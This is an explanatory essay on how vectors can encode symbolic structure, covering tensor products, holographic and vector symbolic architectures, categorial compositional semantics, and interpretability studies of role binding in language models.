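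## Encoding symbolic structure in vectors

### Multiplying words by roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which bind words to roles by multiplication. Each word (the filler) has a vector and so does each role. Their tensor product is a grid that contains every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole sentence:

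*S* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ

Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" (4, 1), as in the earlier example, and let the subject role be (1, 2) and the object role (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

| | cats ⊗ subject | dogs ⊗ object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 6, 8 |
| Bottom row | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Subtracting the first column of the sum from the second gives the vector for who chases, (8, 3) − (6, 2) = (2, 1), which is "cats". Doubling the first column and subtracting the second gives the vector for who is chased, (12, 4) − (8, 3) = (4, 1), which is "dogs". The sum for "dogs chase cats" has the same first column, (6, 2), but its second column is (10, 3), so the two sentences no longer share a representation.

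Recovering a filler in this way is called unbinding. It multiplies the grid by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the filler's role and 0 with every other role. In the example, these unbinding vectors are (−1, 1) for the subject and (2, −1) for the object. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) explains that such vectors always exist if the roles are linearly independent, which means that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding is then exact. If the object role were (2, 4), twice the subject role, the grid would preserve only cats + 2 × dogs = (10, 3), and the vectors for the two animals could not be separated.

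Role vectors with two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers. Fillers have no such limit, so a system can have thousands of words, some of them very similar, and still recover each one exactly.

With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid is the two word vectors side by side, so placing them end to end is a special case of the tensor product in which the roles don't overlap.

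The grids grow quickly when sentences are nested. In "mice know that cats chase dogs", the filler for what the mice know is itself a sentence. If words and roles have 10 numbers each, "cats chase dogs" needs 100 numbers, the sentence containing it needs 1,000, and one more level of nesting needs 10,000. Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on depth, such as four levels. Sentences of different depths also have grids of different sizes, so a dot product can't compare them.

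### Keeping the size fixed

Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that a mind might compress the vectors for the parts of a thing into one vector of the same size, which could then serve as a part of something larger. He did not say how to do the compression. Jordan Pollack trained a network to do it, but training was slow and the network's success with new structures varied widely. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, used a fixed operation that needs no training, called circular convolution. For two vectors *c* and *x* of three numbers each, it gives

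*t*₀ = *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₁*x*₂

*t*₁ = *c*₁*x*₀ + *c*₀*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂

*t*₂ = *c*₂*x*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₀*x*₂

These are the nine entries of the tensor product, added in groups of three. The result is the same size as *c* and *x*, so one can bind it again as often as needed.

Nine numbers do not fit into three without loss, so unbinding is only approximate. To recover *x* from *t*, Plate uses a similar operation called circular correlation. Its first number is

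*c*₀*t*₀ + *c*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*t*₂ = (*c*₀² + *c*₁² + *c*₂²)*x*₀ + (*c*₀*c*₁ + *c*₁*c*₂ + *c*₀*c*₂)(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

Plate draws the *n* entries of each vector at random, with mean zero and variance 1/*n*. Their squares then add up to about 1, so the first term is close to *x*₀. The second term is noise with mean zero. For long vectors, the noise is about as large as *x* but points in a random direction. The result has a cosine of about 0.7 with *x* and close to 0 with unrelated vectors, so it is easy to recognise as *x*.

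Plate's method belongs to the vector symbolic architectures, whose members differ mainly in how they bind. Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate a simpler member, which multiplies matching entries. They store the birthplaces of two American presidents in one vector:

*y* = Virginia ⊙ Washington + Texas ⊙ Johnson

Dividing *y* by the vector for Johnson then gives approximately the vector for Texas. If every entry is +1 or −1, dividing is the same as multiplying, so the calculation is easy to follow with vectors of eight numbers.

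| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| Washington | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Virginia | 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Johnson | −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Texas | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Virginia ⊙ Washington | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| Texas ⊙ Johnson | −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1 |
| *y* (the sum) | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, −2, −2, 2 |
| *y* ⊙ Johnson | 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, −2, −2, −2 |

The last row is Texas plus a leftover, Virginia ⊙ Washington ⊙ Johnson, which does not resemble any of the four vectors. The last row's dot product is 8 with Texas and 0 with each of the other three. A clean-up memory uses this difference to recover Texas. It stores a copy of every known vector, compares the noisy result with all of them, and returns the best match.

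### How much one vector can hold

Each additional pair adds more noise. With *K* pairs of random vectors of *d* numbers, the dot product of the noisy result with the right answer is about *d*, while its dot product with a wrong answer is typically about √(*Kd*) above or below zero, a ratio of √(*d*/*K*). The following estimates are for vectors of 500 numbers and a clean-up memory of 1,000 items.

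| Pairs stored | Ratio | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9 | almost none |
| 10 | 7.1 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 5.0 | about 1 in 20 |
| 50 | 3.2 | about half |

Because the ratio depends on *d*/*K*, a vector ten times as long can hold ten times as many pairs with about the same ratio. Plate's convolution scales the same way, with roughly as much extra noise as one more pair would add. Plate reports that 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. Identifying those items takes about 60 bits, far less than 512 numbers can carry. The vector contains enough information to recognise its parts but not to reconstruct them, so decoding requires the clean-up memory.

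Comparing a result with a thousand vectors in the clean-up memory, each a thousand numbers long, takes a million multiplications, while binding by fast convolution takes a small fraction of that. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) describes an attempt to make clean-up as fast as binding. A deeper problem is that the memory can return only vectors it already holds. If the answer to a question is a whole clause that the person has just thought of, the system must either have stored that clause as a new item or continue with the noisy version.

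Noise also builds up when a system unbinds one level after another without cleaning up in between. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) argues that this limits how deeply holographic vectors can nest in practice, and promotes a rival scheme in which binding is exactly reversible. Exact reversal solves only part of the problem. In the presidents example, multiplying by Johnson twice restores the original vector perfectly, but the other pair still leaves noise.

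### Order, lists and trees

Binding by multiplication ignores order, since *a* ⊙ *b* equals *b* ⊙ *a*. Many schemes therefore add a permutation, a fixed shuffling of a vector's entries that one can undo. Swapping the two numbers of the second animal is enough to distinguish the earlier sentences. "Cats, dogs" becomes (2, 1) + (1, 4) = (3, 5), and "dogs, cats" becomes (4, 1) + (1, 2) = (5, 3). For a longer list, the system shuffles the second item once, the third twice and so on:

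list = *a* + ρ(*b*) + ρ(ρ(*c*))

Undoing the shuffle twice restores *c* and leaves *a* and *b* scrambled, as noise for the clean-up memory to remove.

A tree needs two different shuffles, L for a left branch and R for a right branch. The sentence "John loves Mary", with "loves Mary" as a phrase on the right, is then

L(John) + R(L(loves) + R(Mary))

To recover the verb, the system undoes R and then L. The order of the shuffles has to matter, because otherwise the left branch of a right branch would look the same as the right branch of a left branch. Multiplying by one vector for "left" and another for "right" would cause this confusion. Random shuffles avoid it, but two shuffles that only shift all the entries by different amounts do not.

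Addition can also lose information about which people belong to the same thought. If a system encodes "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" by binding each person to a role and adding the results, the sum doesn't show whether John loves Mary or Sally. Hinton's role features had the same problem. One remedy is to bind each complete thought to its own vector before adding, so that John and Mary share a tag that Bill and Sally lack.

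Piantadosi and colleagues say these operations let vectors represent essentially all the data structures that cognitive scientists use, including lists, trees and graphs. Kleyko and colleagues add that a new symbol needs only a new random vector, not a larger space. This removes one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints, that a network of the 1980s could gain capacity only by changing its structure. Precision still limits how much a single vector can hold, as memory limits how much an ordinary computer can store.

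### Letting grammar direct the combination

In the schemes so far, every word is a vector of the same kind, and a verb is one more filler. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, instead treat a verb as something that acts on nouns. A noun has the grammatical type *n*, and a transitive verb has the type *nʳ s nˡ*, which means that it yields a sentence (*s*) when it has a noun on each side. In "John likes Mary", the types in order are

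*n* (*nʳ s nˡ*) *n* → *s*

Each noun cancels the matching part of the verb's type, much as a number cancels its inverse, and only *s* remains. If anything else is left over, the words do not form a sentence. Each cancellation corresponds to a calculation with vectors, so the grammar determines which numbers to multiply.

For a transitive verb in the simplest case, the calculation is

sentence = Σᵢⱼ subjectᵢ · verbᵢⱼ · objectⱼ

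Let Rex be (1, 0) and Tom (0, 1), and let the verb "chases" be a grid of 0s and 1s with a row for each possible chaser and a column for each animal that could be chased. If Rex chases Tom and that is the only chase, the only 1 is in Rex's row and Tom's column. "Rex chases Tom" then has the value 1, for true, and "Tom chases Rex" has the value 0, for false.

Coecke and colleagues handle "not" in the same way, as a matrix that swaps true and false. Applying it twice restores the original, so double negation works, which it could not when "not" was a vector to add. They can also represent degrees. If "likes" is three-quarters love and one-quarter hate, it is (0.75, 0.25) on two axes for loving and hating, and "does not like" is (0.25, 0.75). The dot product of "John likes Mary" with "John loves Mary" is 3/4, and with "John does not like Mary" it is 3/8. Coecke and colleagues concede that 3/8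 may seem odd for a sentence and its denial, and the cosine, 0.6, is even odder. The swap is correct for truth values, but when "likes" is a mixture, "not" just exchanges the proportions of love and hate.

The main advantage over tensor products is that all sentences end up in the same space, whatever their grammar, so one can compare "John sleeps" with "John does not like Mary". The drawback is that some words require very many numbers. If nouns and sentences have 300 numbers each, an adjective that turns one noun vector into another needs 300 × 300 = 90,000, and a transitive verb needs 27 million. These numbers have to be supplied or learned for every verb, including rare ones. The 2010 paper sets out the mathematics with toy examples and leaves the problem of obtaining the numbers for later work.

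Bolt and colleagues apply the same grammar to conceptual spaces, where a noun is a convex region instead of a vector. In their example, yellow requires red and green light of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and bananas can be anything from green to yellow. A yellow banana is whatever lies in both regions. The meaning of "soft", however, depends on the noun. On a texture scale from 0 (liquid) to 1 (solid), a soft banana is at or below 0.35 and a soft apple is at or below 0.6, so a soft apple can be firmer than the firmest banana, which is at 0.5.

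In Bolt and colleagues' model, the verb "taste" takes a noun and a taste and returns an event that is good or bad, and surprising or expected. Tasting a sweet green banana is good and surprising, while tasting sweet beer is bad and surprising. The researchers wrote these entries by hand and restricted "taste" to bananas and beer. Their definition of "soft" also lists a separate limit for each fruit, so it doesn't cover pears. The grammar ensures that the parts fit together, but it doesn't explain how people extend "soft" to a new noun.

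Grammar in this approach remains symbolic. Discrete types determine which expressions can combine, and vectors and regions represent their content. The approach therefore draws on both sides of the dispute, but it relies more on symbolic structure than Smolensky's scheme does.

### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. They argued that when someone writes "cats chase dogs", the word "cats" is on the page and can affect whatever reads it, but a tensor product has no such parts. The grid for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (6, 8) and (2, 3), and neither (2, 1) nor (4, 1) appears in it. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that parts missing from the grid cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why thought is systematic.

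The example makes their objection harder to dismiss, because the grid can be divided into parts in more than one way. Binding (6, 2) to the role (1, 0) and (8, 3) to the role (0, 1) gives the same four numbers, so "cats" is a part only relative to a choice of roles.

Smolensky answered that only the activities of single units have causal effects in a network, but that the parts are still needed to explain what the network does. Suppose the connections leading out of the grid give the next group of units the second column minus the first. That group then receives (2, 1) when cats are the subject and (4, 1) when dogs are, whatever the object is. The subject affects what happens next even though no unit in the grid stands for it. Without such connections, the parts would exist only in a researcher's analysis. So the parts of a tensor product can be causes, but whether they are depends on how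 the rest of the network uses the grid.

Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated the objection that a network *can* be systematic but doesn't have to be. Tensor products partly answer this, since one operation binds any filler to any role, but they don't explain why a mind would use that operation. Aizawa argued that symbolic theories have a similar gap.

### The charge of mere implementation

If the parts are there and do their work, the other half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma applies, and the network seems to be just a way of running a symbol system. One response is that it can carry out steps that a symbol system lacks. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats", a symbol machine finds the two nouns and exchanges them. With the roles used here, a network can instead triple the first column of the grid and subtract the second, then use the result as the new second column:

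3 × (6, 2) − (8, 3) = (10, 3)

This is the correct grid for "dogs chase cats", and the same rule works for any two nouns. The network never extracts "cats" or "dogs". The rule is a simple case of the whole-pattern operations that Chalmers described.

The procedure differs from the symbolic one, but the result is the same, and the rule works because of the roles that the designer built in. A defender of symbols could say that this explains how the brain swaps two nouns quickly but leaves the theory of thought unchanged. Fixed-size vectors give a better reason to resist this view, because they make errors that an ideal symbol system would not. They should fail more often as the number of bindings grows, and should confuse similar fillers more often than dissimilar ones. Human memory has limits of this general kind, but so would a symbol system with a small and unreliable memory. To decide between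 the two, researchers would have to compare detailed error rates, such as how quickly accuracy falls with each added binding.

The charge is not a serious problem for Piantadosi and colleagues, because they want vectors to implement symbolic theories. But in that case, the success of these schemes is evidence only that vectors can encode structured thoughts, not that thought can do without structure.

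### Similarity between bound structures

Leonidas Doumas, John Hummel and Andrea Martin have criticised tensor products and vector symbolic architectures for getting similarities wrong when concepts combine, particularly in how a filler relates to its role. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. The dot product of two bound pairs is the product of the separate dot products:

(*f* ⊗ *r*) · (*g* ⊗ *s*) = (*f* · *g*)(*r* · *s*)

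If two fillers have a cosine of 0.8 and so do their roles, the bound pairs have a cosine of 0.64. If the roles are at right angles, the bound pairs have a cosine of 0 however similar the fillers are, so the vector for a cat chasing is unrelated to the vector for the same cat being chased. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then match only in the verb. If the word vectors are of equal length and at right angles, the two sentences have a cosine of 1/3, although they are about the same animals and the same activity.

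One remedy is to use roles that overlap. The subject and object roles in the first example have a cosine of 0.95, so the vectors for cats as subject and cats as object also have a cosine of 0.95, and unbinding is still exact. But overlapping roles make unbinding more sensitive to noise. With roles of length 1 and a cosine of 0.95, random errors in the grid lead to errors about three times as large after unbinding as they would with roles at right angles.

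Vector symbolic architectures offer another remedy. Their bound pairs are the same size as single words, so the system can add the plain words to the sentence along with the pairs. The two sentences then share four of their six vectors, and their cosine rises from 0.33 to 0.67. Plate argues in *Estimating Analogical Similarity by Dot-Products of Holographic Reduced Representations* that suitable encodings can make dot products reflect the structure two situations share, and discusses the conditions for this. The extra vectors take up capacity, and the weight on the plain words has to be fixed in advance, because a theorist who set it separately for each experiment could match almost any similarity ratings.

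Hummel and Keith Holyoak developed a different kind of binding, in which units for a filler and its role fire at the same moment. "Cats" can then keep the same pattern in every role, which avoids the distortion. Kleyko and colleagues doubt that this could work for structures with several levels, which would need many time steps in a complicated sequence. They also point out that long-term memory cannot directly store a pattern of timing.

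### Binding needs unlike vectors, similarity needs like ones

Eight American presidents were born in Virginia. Suppose a system stores a sum of president-birthplace pairs for these eight and for Lyndon Johnson, who was born in Texas. Its vectors reflect how similar presidents are, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two. When the system multiplies the sum by Johnson, the Washington pair contributes half of the Virginia vector plus noise, because Washington ⊙ Johnson has an average entry of 0.5. The other seven Virginians do the same, so the result contains Texas once and Virginia four times, and the clean-up memory wrongly returns Virginia. With random vectors of 500 numbers, Virginia's total contribution would typically be only about 0.13, and the system would correctly return Texas.

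Piantadosi and colleagues list this conflict among their open problems, but it is fairly narrow, because only the vectors that serve as cues must be nearly at right angles. In a sentence the cues are a handful of roles, whose vectors can be random, while the noun vectors can keep the similarities that a model learned from text. Similar fillers make the clean-up harder. To tell apart two bird vectors with a cosine of 0.95 as reliably as the vectors for two unrelated words, the system needs about twenty times as many dimensions. But confusing similar concepts, such as a robin and a sparrow, is a more human mistake than confusing unrelated ones.

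Plate's method also requires entries that look random, which learned vectors may not have. Building a concept by adding random vectors for its features can satisfy both requirements. If a robin is bird + small + red and a penguin is bird + large + swims, their cosine is about 1/3, and each still looks like a random vector. This places fillers that share features near each other, in the spirit of Tversky's feature lists. It doesn't help with the presidents, who share too many features for their vectors to work well as cues.

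Concepts often have to serve as cues for memory, because people can ask themselves what they know about almost anything. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest separate projections, which would give each concept one vector for judging similarity and another for binding. The simplest way to do this is to assign each concept a random vector as a label and link it to the learned vector. The label resembles no other label, stays the same in every thought about the same thing, and can be used to retrieve stored information about it. This label would be a vector, but it would do the job that defenders of the language of thought assign to a mental symbol. The learned vector would hold what the encyclopedia entry on concepts calls a conception.

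## Whether trained networks build structured representations

Smolensky worked out by hand how tensor products could let vectors keep track of who chases whom. A network that learns from data isn't given this method, but if it correctly answers questions about "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", its vectors must distinguish the two. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether networks learn to use tensor products on their own.

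### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Their method, DISCOVER, works on networks in which one part (the encoder) turns an input into a vector and another part (the decoder) produces the answer from that vector. Suppose the network reverses lists of letters, so that "Q M Z" becomes "Z M Q". The researchers describe each list as a set of letters in roles and fit this equation to the encoder's vectors:

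*E* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Training adjusts the letter vectors *f*, the role vectors *r*, and the numbers in *W* and *b* until *E* is as close as possible to the encoder's output. Multiplying by *W* and adding *b* turns the grid of 400 products into the 64 numbers that the network uses. The researchers then give the decoder *E* in place of the encoder's output and count how often it still writes the whole answer correctly.

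A network does not have to fit such an equation. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the equation requires that

*E*(Q M Z) − *E*(Q S) + *E*(V S) = *E*(V M Z)

because Q and S cancel. This is the parallelogram from word analogies, applied to lists, and most of the functions that a network could learn would violate it.

The equation does not find the roles. The researchers choose them, and for the lists they compared five schemes.

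| Scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | second | 6 |
| From the right | third from last | 6 |
| From both ends | second, and third from last | 21 |
| By neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No structure | present | 1 |

The researchers trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, ten times for each combination of network and task. With roles counted from both ends, average accuracy after the substitution was above 99 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other. The scheme without structure did badly every time. Roles based on neighbours did worse than roles counted from both ends, although they gave the equation many more numbers to adjust, so the good fits don't come from flexibility alone. The scheme without structure worked fairly well when networks were trained to sort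 letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it.

### From small networks to language models

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop because it is the first token at which a model that reads from left to right can have information about the whole sentence. They took the full stop's vector from seven language models and trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding sentence. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, both with the models' own vectors and with vectors from the equation.

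With longer sentences, the decoder did better on the equation's vectors than on the model's own, even though it had trained only on the model's. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it reproduced 96 per cent of sentences from the equation's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has a noisy version of an exact structure. Alternatively, the structure itself could be exact, and the decoder could do worse on the model's vectors because the vector for the full stop also carries information about what might come next, which the equation leaves out.

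A trained decoder can read information that the language model does not use, a problem that also arises with brain recordings. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on GPT-OSS. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the part of the prompt that varied between problems with the equation's vectors, then let the model finish the task. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. Without the substitution, the model's accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the rest. With the best set of roles, the substitution changed its average accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

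In the best role schemes, which were specific to each task, every token's vector contains all the tokens before it. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in a role that combines the positions of both words, roughly "subject noun, relative to the object noun". The Python task needed 3,771 such roles. A simpler scheme, in which each token's vector contains only that token, did worse on all six tasks.

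### Moving "clever"

If a sentence's vector is a sum of words in roles, one should be able to change a single part of it. To move a word *f* from one role to another, the researchers subtract one product and add another:

*E*′ = *E* − *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*ₒₗ) + *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*ₙₑᵥᵥ)

Here *r*<sub>old</sub> is the old role and *r*<sub>new</sub> is the new one. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the edit subtracts "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adds it as an adjective of the object. In the network's output, the lawyer is then the clever one. In the present-tense task, edits that moved an adjective from object to subject worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89 per cent of the time, and moving a relative clause worked 96 per cent.

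The same method can replace a word or number. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

An edit usually has to change several vectors, because the vectors of later tokens also carry information about the edited word. Changing only the word's own vector worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less often for moving one. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly in its own vector and to spread information about its position across the sentence.

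These edits might work only by changing word order. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. In the first sentence, it moves from a phrase modifying the subject to the object, and in the second, from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If the model tracked only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence would work in the other. In pairs like this one, edits borrowed from the other sentence almost never worked, while edits calculated for the sentence itself worked at least 94 per cent of the time. With relative clauses, however, borrowed edits worked in up to 61 per cent of cases, so the roles the model assigns to words depend partly on grammar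 and partly on word order.

### Words in roles the equation has not seen

The equation could fit a network that doesn't combine words and roles systematically. Suppose a network has one arbitrary vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", like Hinton's role features. With enough adjustable parameters, the equation can fit each pair's vector separately.

To rule this out, the researchers left some pairs out when they fitted the equation. For instance, they left out C in third place but included C in other places and other letters in third place. If the network's vectors for the pairs are unrelated, the vectors for the included pairs can't be used to predict the missing ones. For a list with *n* unseen pairs, the best strategy would then be to assign the *n* leftover letters to the *n* empty places at random, which is right 1/*n*! of the time, or 50 per cent for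 two pairs and 4 per cent for four.

The equation did much better than this for every network except GPT-OSS doing arithmetic and the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters. With two unseen pairs in an arithmetic problem, accuracy in a preliminary test was 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other five tasks was between 94 and 100 per cent. GPT-OSS may represent a 7 in first place and a 7 in third place more independently than it represents a noun as subject and as object.

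These results depend on adding a penalty for using more dimensions in the equation than necessary. For the full-stop vectors, accuracy with five unseen pairs was zero without the penalty. With it, accuracy was between 86 and 90 per cent in the three models the researchers checked. The penalty is reasonable because it makes memorising separate pairs harder. It did not create the regularity, since no penalty could help the equation predict vectors that had nothing in common. As a control, the researchers built a network with a random vector for every pair. The equation fitted these vectors almost perfectly when all the pairs were used to fit it, but failed when some were left out.

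So a close fit alone is weak evidence of binding, and the test on pairs left out when fitting the equation is much stronger evidence. But the network's training included all of those pairs, so the test shows how its vectors are arranged but not whether it could handle a new combination.

### What a close fit leaves open

Because the researchers supply the roles, a good fit shows that those roles include everything the network needs for the task, but not that the network makes all the same distinctions. For example, an equation with roles counted from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they assumed the same roles at every layer of GPT-OSS, although its layers probably differ. An earlier version of the method could find roles without researchers supplying them.

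The method also can't distinguish Smolensky's scheme from related ones, because with a suitable *W* the equation can reproduce every major vector symbolic architecture, including Plate's. It doesn't show how a network makes its vectors either, since an ordinary transformer has no built-in step that calculates tensor products. And a short program could solve all the tasks perfectly, which isn't true of everyday language.

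McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately symbolic. On this view, which Smolensky calls limitivism, symbols remain part of the theory but describe the network only approximately. As evidence, they cite the 90 per cent average for edits to GPT-OSS, which is high but not perfect. However, an edit can fail because the network uses symbols inexactly or because the fitted equation is slightly wrong, and the average does not separate these causes. The edits therefore support the claim that the network uses words in roles more strongly than the claim that it does so inexactly.

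### Roles and fillers behind other methods

Researchers study a network's activations with several methods, and each seems to reveal a different kind of structure. Zhang and McCoy argue that four of these methods work because the activations are tensor products. They fitted the same kind of equation to six models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", and then derived each method from that equation.

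- **Analogies.** Two sentences that differ only in their subject have vectors that differ by *W*((*f*₂ − *f*₁) ⊗ *r*), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two subjects and *r* is the subject role. Every other term cancels, so replacing "actor" with "linguist" is the same step whatever the verb and object.
- **Probes.** A probe that reads off the subject does the same job as unbinding. One can calculate its weights from the equation by undoing *W*, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with each word's vector.
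- **Sparse autoencoders.** These are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. In the derived version, each feature is one word in one role, such as "actor as subject".
- **Activation patching.** Researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. If only the subject differs between the runs, the equation predicts the copied activation without the second run.

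The derived versions worked about as well as the ordinary ones. On lists of digits, analogies between the networks' vectors gave the right list 99.2 per cent of the time, even though Zhang and McCoy allowed the vectors in the question as answers, as Linzen had recommended. The derived probes succeeded and failed at the same positions as trained probes. In patching, the effects of real and predicted activations across layers and words correlated at more than 0.999 in all three language models.

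Most of these successes don't require a tensor product, however. The terms in an analogy cancel whenever a sentence's vector is a sum with one term per word and role, even if "actor as subject" has nothing in common with "actor as object". Patching would also work with such a sum. Zhang and McCoy's equation for patching had 128 numbers for each filler, and the sentences used only 82 different words, so it could store a separate vector for every pair of word and role. The probes are more informative because the derived versions use the same word vectors for subjects and objects. Zhang and McCoy also report that their equation generalized to pairs they had left out, which distinguishes their account from a simple sum.

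The fit was also looser for language models. It explained over 90 per cent of the variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but the lower bound for language models was 60 per cent. The unexplained variation may be irrelevant to who does what to whom, but a complete account of these activations would have to explain it.

### Binding with shared tags

A transformer can also bind words without putting them into one vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied prompts that state facts about several people, such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." They found that models add the same tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of words that belong together:

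Greg + *b*₁, nurse + *b*₁, Laura + *b*₂, physicist + *b*₂

The model answers a question about Greg by retrieving the job with Greg's tag. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by adding *b*₂ − *b*₁ to Greg's vector and *b*₁ − *b*₂ to Laura's. This swapped the two people's tags, and the model answered as if Greg were the physicist. The tags do not depend on the words they are attached to, so the same two tags work for any pair of people and jobs.

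This resembles the remedy for "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" in vector symbolic architectures, where each complete thought gets its own tag. It differs from a tensor product because the model adds the tag instead of multiplying by it. Adding is enough here because Greg and the nurse stay in separate vectors. If the model summed all four vectors, the tags would no longer show who has which job.

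Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used the tags to read whole statements from a model. Their propositional probes first identify the names and jobs in the activations, then pair those whose tags match. The output is a list of statements such as *WorksAs(Greg, nurse)*. Probes trained on simple sentences also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When a hidden instruction or a gender stereotype led the model to give a wrong answer, the probes often still recovered the facts stated in the text. The probes cover only a fixed list of names and properties. Reading a statement from activations is also weaker evidence than the tag exchange that the method builds on.

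Researchers using interventions later found that tags are only part of the mechanism. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2026), report that models find a bound word partly by its place in the list. This method becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, so the models rely more on the content of the words there, which an ideal symbol system would not need to do.

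### Attention as unbinding

Dhayalkar (2026) proposes in *Attention as Binding* that attention performs approximate unbinding. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. Dhayalkar treats the query as a request for a role, the keys as stored roles and the values as fillers.

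Suppose the query is for the subject, and the values are "cats" (2, 1) and "dogs" (4, 1). If the key for "cats" scores 4 and the key for "dogs" scores 0, the weights are *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 1) = 0.98 and 0.02. The result is (2.04, 1), which is very close to "cats". If the keys are more alike and score 4 and 3, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the result is (2.54, 1), a blend of the two vectors. Dhayalkar suggests that blends like this explain why models sometimes confuse variables or answer related questions inconsistently.

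The comparison is useful because it predicts when a model should make mistakes, but it is an argument from analogy, based on similar formulas. An attention head can retrieve a word by its role without any vector that binds the word to the role, because the word's key and value belong to the same token. To show that a head's keys stand for roles, researchers would need experiments like the exchange of tags.

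### Behaviour on new combinations

A network with structured vectors should be able to use a familiar word in an unfamiliar place, but for years networks did this badly. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks were almost perfect on new commands that resembled the training set. But when they had seen "jump" only by itself, the best networks were right on about 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice". Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen similarly reported in 2020 that networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

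McCoy and colleagues suggest how structured vectors and such failures can coexist. Word2vec might learn vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" that form a parallelogram. But if "queen" had been missing from the text, word2vec would have no useful vector for it, because it learns each word's vector from that word's own occurrences. Training can thus arrange the combinations a network has seen in a regular pattern without enabling the network to extend that pattern to new ones. McCoy and colleagues offer this as a possibility, not as an established account of transformers.

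In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that the right training can overcome some of these failures. They gave a transformer a long series of small puzzles. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and the network had to work out what "lug fep" meant from a few examples. The meanings changed with every puzzle, so the network had to learn a general way of combining words instead of memorising meanings. On new puzzles, the network and people were each right about 80 per cent of the time, and they made similar mistakes. But networks trained this way failed completely on tests that required longer outputs than those in training or new sentence structures.

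Critics focused on that limit. In a 2025 paper subtitled *Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Tim Woydt and colleagues argue that the method works only on a narrow range of puzzles close to those in training. The objection is fair about productivity, since people can usually follow a sentence somewhat longer than any they have heard. It is weaker against the claim about systematicity, which concerns rearranging familiar parts.

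Current language models are harder to test because nobody can keep "hedgehog" from appearing as a grammatical object in trillions of words of training text. One solution is to test the models on randomly built sentences. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS elaborate sentences about gardeners and illustrators, most of which were almost certainly not in its training data, and it put 94 per cent of the sentences into the passive correctly. This shows that it can rearrange familiar words in familiar constructions. It scored 76 per cent on syllogisms, which shows that combining statements was harder for it than combining words.

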